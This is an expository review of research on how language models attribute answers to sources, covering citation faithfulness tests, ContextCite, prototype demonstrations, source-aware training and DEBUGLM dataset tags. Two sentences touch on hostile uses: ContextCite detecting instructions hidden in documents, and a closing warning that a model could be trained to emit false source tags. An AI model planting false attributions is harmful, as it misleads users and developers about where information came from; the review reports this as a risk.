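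These figures have no baseline, so they don't show how often the model would have cited the same documents without the planted words. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) includes a baseline in its test of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one example, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then appended "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

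The model moved its citation to the altered passage for 14.0 percent of claims on Natural Questions, a set of real search questions. The rates were 9.1 and 14.8 percent on two other question sets based on Wikipedia, and 2.9 percent on one based on web pages. The baseline for these rates is zero by design, because the researchers only altered passages that the model had not cited for the claim. The baseline matters more for passages that the answer already cites for a different claim, where it is 100 percent. With planted words, the model cited these passages somewhere in its answer in 79 to 90 percent of cases, so the high rate is not evidence of a strong effect.

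Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents trained from the same model by reinforcement learning, mainly with rewards for correct answers. None cited significantly better than the original model, and one did 3.0 percentage points worse on the web-based questions. The study could have missed improvements smaller than about 7 points. It also gave the agents fixed passages instead of letting them search as they had in training.

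A citation that moves to a cartoon because of four words is poor evidence of where the answer came from, but the test doesn't reveal the actual source. The model may have read the name in the Ledger article and then put the wrong number after it, or it may have already known the name. A citation that stays in place can also be a post-rationalization. The 14 percent therefore measures how easily wording can misdirect the model's citations, and the share of unfaithful citations could be higher or lower. Khan and Bhuyan add that a model that cites the altered passage may just be following the instruction to answer from the passages, since the words are there.

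In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied what inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct causes it to cite sources. They ran the model twice on a question such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", once with a document that answers the question and once with an unrelated one. They then copied internal values from one run into the other and measured whether this made the model more likely to open a citation or to end the sentence.

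The values at the word "Uganda" in the question had a large effect, even though the question was identical in both runs. The model seems to mark the name as one that also appears in the document, and later layers use this mark to determine whether to cite. The values at the answer were not among the most decisive. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the process that determines whether the model cites may run alongside the one that produces the answer. When they amplified the parts of the model involved in citing by 20 percent, over 90 percent of missing citations appeared, and the accuracy of the answers barely changed.

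The experiment may overstate the importance of matching names. The unrelated documents were about other subjects, so a matching name was enough to tell them from the related ones. A document about Uganda that doesn't mention its capital would be a harder test of whether the model cites a document because it contains the fact or only because it contains the name.

A score labeled "faithfulness" may not measure how much a model relied on the documents it cites. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026), an evaluation of answers to scientific questions, reports a "citation faithfulness" of 0.417 for GPT-5.5, which gave the most relevant answers, and 0.758 for a system with added steps for correcting citations. The paper takes the low score as a sign that GPT-5.5 relied little on the documents it cited. But the score comes from RAGAs, a tool that checks whether the text supports the answer, so it does not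 measure how much the documents influenced the answer.

### Removing parts of the prompt

Testing whether a training document influenced an answer requires retraining the model, but testing a document in the prompt only requires deleting it and rerunning the model, which takes seconds. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses such deletions to score each sentence in the prompt's documents by its effect on a statement in the answer.

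ContextCite deletes a random half or so of the sentences, measures the probability that the model would still write the same statement, and repeats this with other random selections. It then fits a simple formula to the results:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the original statement, and $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ stays in the prompt and 0 if not. The weight $w_i$ is the sentence's score. The left side is the log odds, which, unlike a probability, can take any value. The fitting procedure pushes most weights to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences.

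Suppose a prompt contains the sentences "The museum opens at ten" (A) and "Visitors can enter from ten o'clock" (B), and some sentences about the café. A user asks when the museum opens, and the model answers "At ten". The table shows what might happen when ContextCite deletes A, B or both.

| Sentences kept | Probability of "At ten" | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| A only | 0.95 | 2.94 |
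| B only | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| Neither | 0.05 | −2.94 |

The log odds average 2.94 with A and 0 without it, so A gets a weight of about 2.94, and so does B. The sentences about the café get zero. Deleting one sentence at a time would have given A and B zero as well, because each can replace the other. The formula is an approximation. When both sentences are missing, it predicts log odds of −1.47, but the actual value is −2.94.

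In a real example about the weather in Antarctica, the documents had 98 sentences, and 32 random deletions were enough to find the two mainly responsible for the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on two small models with questions and news summaries. With 32 deletions, it predicted the effect of removing sentences at least as well as the alternatives, which included deleting one sentence at a time and comparing sentences by meaning. Attention weights did almost as well for one model but poorly for the other.

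ContextCite finds the sentences that caused the model's answer, which may not support it. If the model wrongly answers "At nine" because it misread a sentence about the café's opening hours, a search for support finds nothing, but ContextCite finds the sentence about the café, so a reader can see the mistake. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that a model recognized its own wrong answers better when they showed it only the most influential sentences than when they showed it all the documents. In tests with instructions hidden in a document, ContextCite ranked the hidden text first in more than 95 percent of cases.

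If no sentence has much effect, the answer probably came from the model's parameters, and ContextCite can't identify which training text led to it. It also needs dozens of extra runs for each answer, which may be too slow for everyday use but takes far less compute than retraining.

### Example programs as prototypes

A prompt can also contain solved examples, called demonstrations, that show the model how to do a task. *PROTOCODE* (Bodla and Yang, 2025) selects demonstrations for code generation and calls them prototypes. The language model first turns each of 75,000 programming problems, with solutions in nine languages, into a vector. A small network then learns one representative vector per programming language, and the real example nearest to each vector becomes the prototype, much as Vamshi and Yang chose typical situations for simulated cars.

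The table gives results on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, and MBPP+, a version with stricter tests. The measure, pass@10, is the percentage of problems for which at least one of ten generated programs passes all the tests. The third column shows the best of three other ways of choosing demonstrations.

| Model | MBPP, no examples | MBPP, best other method | MBPP, prototypes | MBPP+, no examples | MBPP+, prototypes |
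|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Llama3.2-1B | 4.2 | 6.1 | 5.8 | 3.7 | 5.0 |
| Falcon3-1B | 6.3 | 5.0 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 5.0 |
| Starcoder-1B | 4.0 | 3.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2.5coder-0.5B | 11.6 | 9.5 | 12.2 | 10.0 | 10.8 |
| Codellama-7B | 11.6 | 7.9 | 12.2 | 9.0 | 10.3 |

Prototypes raised pass@10 on MBPP by 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points. For Falcon3, prototypes lowered pass@10 on MBPP+, and for Llama3.2 another method did better. The paper gives no error ranges, and all these models solve few of the problems. For four of the six models, even the best of the other methods was worse than using no examples, so the choice of demonstrations clearly affects the output. But Bodla and Yang choose their prototypes once per model, not for each problem, so the prototypes can't explain why the model solved one problem with a loop and another with a dictionary.

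To explain individual tokens, Bodla and Yang calculate a score for each token of the generated program. They add up the prototypes' vectors to get $z_a$, take the dot product with the token's vector $z_w$, and use the gradient of this product with respect to $z_w$:

$$\frac{\partial (z_a \cdot z_w)}{\partial z_w} = z_a$$

The gradient is the sum of the prototypes, so it doesn't depend on the token's own vector. Suppose $z_a$ is (3, 1) and two tokens have the vectors (2, 0) and (0, 5). The dot products are 6 and 5, but the gradient is (3, 1) for both. Every token in every program therefore gets the same score, which doesn't show how the prototypes affected any particular token.

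The paper reports different average scores for eight kinds of code, with exception handling lowest for all six models. The formula as printed can't produce such differences, so they must come from another step in the calculation. Using the dot product would give tokens different scores, but these would measure similarity, not influence. ContextCite's approach would work better. Deleting one prototype from the prompt and measuring the change in each token's probability would show which parts of the program depend on it.

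### Libraries of past cases

Demonstrations come closer to case-based reasoning when the system looks up past cases for each new problem. The system in *Case-Based Reasoning with Language Models for Classification of Logical Fallacies* (Sourati, Ilievski and colleagues, 2023) finds arguments similar to a new one and adds them to the input. An attention layer then picks out the useful parts of these cases, and a classifier classifies the fallacy. With one retrieved case, the best model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.599 to 0.657.

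The system also changes which similarities count when it searches for cases. For the argument "There was a thunderstorm with rain therefore I did not finish my homework", a search by wording might return other sentences about storms. Sourati and colleagues had language models add the argument's goal, a counterargument, an explanation or its bare structure ("There was an X with Y therefore I did not do Z"), so the search could match on those instead. Seeing the matching structure also gives a person a better idea of why the system chose the case.

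The best results used only a tenth of the stored cases, so the model evidently doesn't need the closest match available, and a displayed case may be one of many that would have worked. The model also outputs only one of thirteen labels. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* applies a similar idea to generated text by placing stored procedures in the prompt. ContextCite's deletions could test whether a retrieved case changed a particular claim in that text.

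### Training a model to name its documents

Models have been unreliable when citing sources from memory. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which older chatbots invented as many as 91.4 percent of their references. One likely reason is that ordinary training text seldom includes its source, so the model has little chance to learn which document the text came from.

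In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) give every training document an identifier and continue training an existing model on the documents with their identifiers included. In a second stage, they use half of the documents to train the model on questions, each followed by an answer and the identifier of the document that contains it. The test questions come from the other half, so the model has to apply what it learned about citing to documents used only in the first stage.

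The 100,000 documents contain facts about invented people, such as "Lora Johnston works at Microsoft Teams". Each document mixes facts about two to four people, and its identifier joins the first three letters of each person's last name, as in "bro-goo-aus-joh". The model may only write identifiers that exist, which prevents invented sources but makes a wrong citation look as real as a right one.

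The position of the identifier made a large difference. When it appeared once at the end of each document, the 1.1-billion-parameter model learned to produce it after reading the whole document but not after a single fact. When it appeared after every sentence, the model answered 88.8 percent of the test questions correctly and named the right document for 47.3 percent of those correct answers. Repeating the identifier lengthened the training text by about 80 percent and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. To reduce these drawbacks, Khalifa and colleagues kept one identifier at the end and trained the model to recite the rest of the document before writing the identifier. This also worked but makes every answer longer.

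Training also had to include each document with its sentences in several orders. Repeating the same facts in other documents improved the model's answers but not its citations. Documents with more facts were harder to cite. Random eight-digit identifiers lowered the share of correct citations to 39.8 percent. To check whether the model was guessing from last names, Khalifa and colleagues compared its top ten identifiers for questions about different people with the same last name and found little overlap.

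Each fact in this collection appears in exactly one document, so a correct identifier names the only document from which the model could have learned the fact. That document supports the model's statement and is also a cause of it. If many documents stated the same fact, a correct identifier would show only that the named document supports the statement.

### Citing real documents by title

Huang and colleagues tried the method on real text, using titles as identifiers. Adding the title to the end of each passage, which they call passive indexing, hardly worked, because the model learned to connect the title only with the passage's original wording, and answers to questions rarely state a fact in the same words.

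Their solution, active indexing, adds synthetic text about seven times the size of the original collection. Some of it consists of questions that name a document and ask about its contents, so the model learns to recall what a given source says. The rest consists of answers that combine passages from several documents and cite each by title, so the model learns to recall which source a fact came from. The table gives citation precision, the percentage of citations that are correct, for a 7-billion-parameter model and for GPT-4.1, which received only three examples of the task.

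| Questions about | No added documents | Passive indexing | Active indexing | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 20.0 | 24.1 | 30.9 | 23.0 |
| Web pages | 5.9 | 8.9 | 29.3 | 0.0 |
| Scientific papers | 0.6 | 2.4 | 32.6 | 0.0 |
| Invented documents | 0.9 | 2.4 | 24.4 | – |

Active indexing is a large improvement, but about seven in ten citations are still wrong by these measures. The comparison with GPT-4.1 is not quite fair because its developers had not trained it on these identifiers, a language model had made up titles for web pages that lacked good ones, and the researchers couldn't restrict GPT-4.1 to the list of valid titles.

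The first column of the table shows that even without any added documents, the model's citations for Wikipedia questions were right 20 percent of the time. A model can guess some of these correctly because Wikipedia titles are mostly names of people and things. If a question is about Marie Curie, it can cite "Marie Curie". Such a citation may well support the answer, but the model could produce it without having read the article.

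Huang and colleagues trained a separate model on the invented documents and tested whether it was guessing sources from their titles. They ranked all 6,822 titles by similarity in meaning to the question and answer. The model's precision was 55.9 percent when the right title was among the most similar, and still 40.0 percent when hundreds of other titles were typically more similar. The model therefore uses clues in the titles but has also learned real connections between facts and documents.

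The model learns which title belongs to a document more reliably than it uses that knowledge to cite sources. Given a full document, it named the right title 95.2 percent of the time, compared with 54.2 percent when given only a question and its own answer. With passive indexing and many repetitions, these figures were 74.6 and 6.0 percent, so a model can memorize a document's title and still rarely cite it correctly.

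For long answers, these scores measure whether the cited document implies the claim, as judged by another model. For short answers, they measure whether the citation matches the document the question came from. The invented documents provide the best evidence that a cited document caused the answer, because the model could hardly have learned their contents elsewhere. Facts from Wikipedia and web pages probably also appear in many other texts, including those from the model's original training, which have no identifiers. Only retraining the model without the cited document and its synthetic questions would show whether that document contributed to the answer.

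A model can cite sources it learned in training even when a search fails, because these citations come from its parameters. Huang and colleagues found that they were better than citations to retrieved documents when the search was poor and worse when it was good. Combining both kinds generally worked best.

### Naming a dataset

A developer who wants to fix a harmful answer may care more about which dataset to remove than about any single document. *DEBUGLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives each dataset a tag, such as a special token for a collection of medical questions. The model trains on every example in two forms: the ordinary question and answer, and a version with a debug token before the question and the dataset's tag after the answer. After training, users see normal answers, while a developer can add the debug token to get the tag as well.

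Mo and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter models on five datasets, including medical questions, facts about invented authors, and WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. On new questions from these datasets, the models named the right dataset about 96 percent of the time. A separate 1-billion-parameter classifier, trained to sort text by dataset, did so about 98 percent of the time. The classifier has no access to the model's parameters, so this accuracy is possible without information about what influenced the answer. The datasets cover such different subjects that recognizing the topic is usually enough to identify the dataset.

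Mo and colleagues offer several harder tests as evidence that the tags reflect more than style. When they turned two of the datasets into multiple-choice questions with one-letter answers, DebugLM named the right dataset for most questions, while the comparison methods did much worse. But methods that depend on the answer's text have almost nothing to work with when the answer is a single letter, whereas DebugLM also uses the question. DebugLM also named the right dataset for every reworded question about the invented authors, but all questions about these authors belong to the same dataset. Better evidence is that it distinguished 199 individual authors and 14 kinds of harmful content more accurately than the other methods.

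In another test, each answer required facts from two sources, each with its own tag. Both tags appeared among ten generated answers more than 99 percent of the time, but only 30 percent of one model's answers and 21 percent of the other's were correct. The models could evidently recognize which sources a question was about without being able to use their contents.

The WMDP results show that a correct tag may not identify what caused the answer. Qwen-3-8B answered 77.1 percent of the WMDP questions correctly before this training and 78.2 percent afterwards, when it attributed all of its answers to WMDP. It must have learned most of this knowledge in its original training, for which DebugLM has no tag. The tag correctly identifies the dataset that the question resembles, but removing that dataset would probably change few of the answers.

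The tag is much more likely to identify a cause for questions about the invented authors, since Qwen-3-8B's accuracy on them rose from 8.1 to 97.3 percent. A developer could estimate how likely this is for any dataset by comparing the model's answers before and after training on it, or by training the model once without it.

The tags are useful even when they don't identify a cause. Mo and colleagues also trained the models to refuse questions related to a dataset when a developer puts its tag in the prompt. The models refused almost all questions from the chosen dataset and almost none from the others. This blocks a topic without removing the model's knowledge of it. They warn that someone could deliberately train a model to produce false tags, making invented information appear to come from a trusted source.
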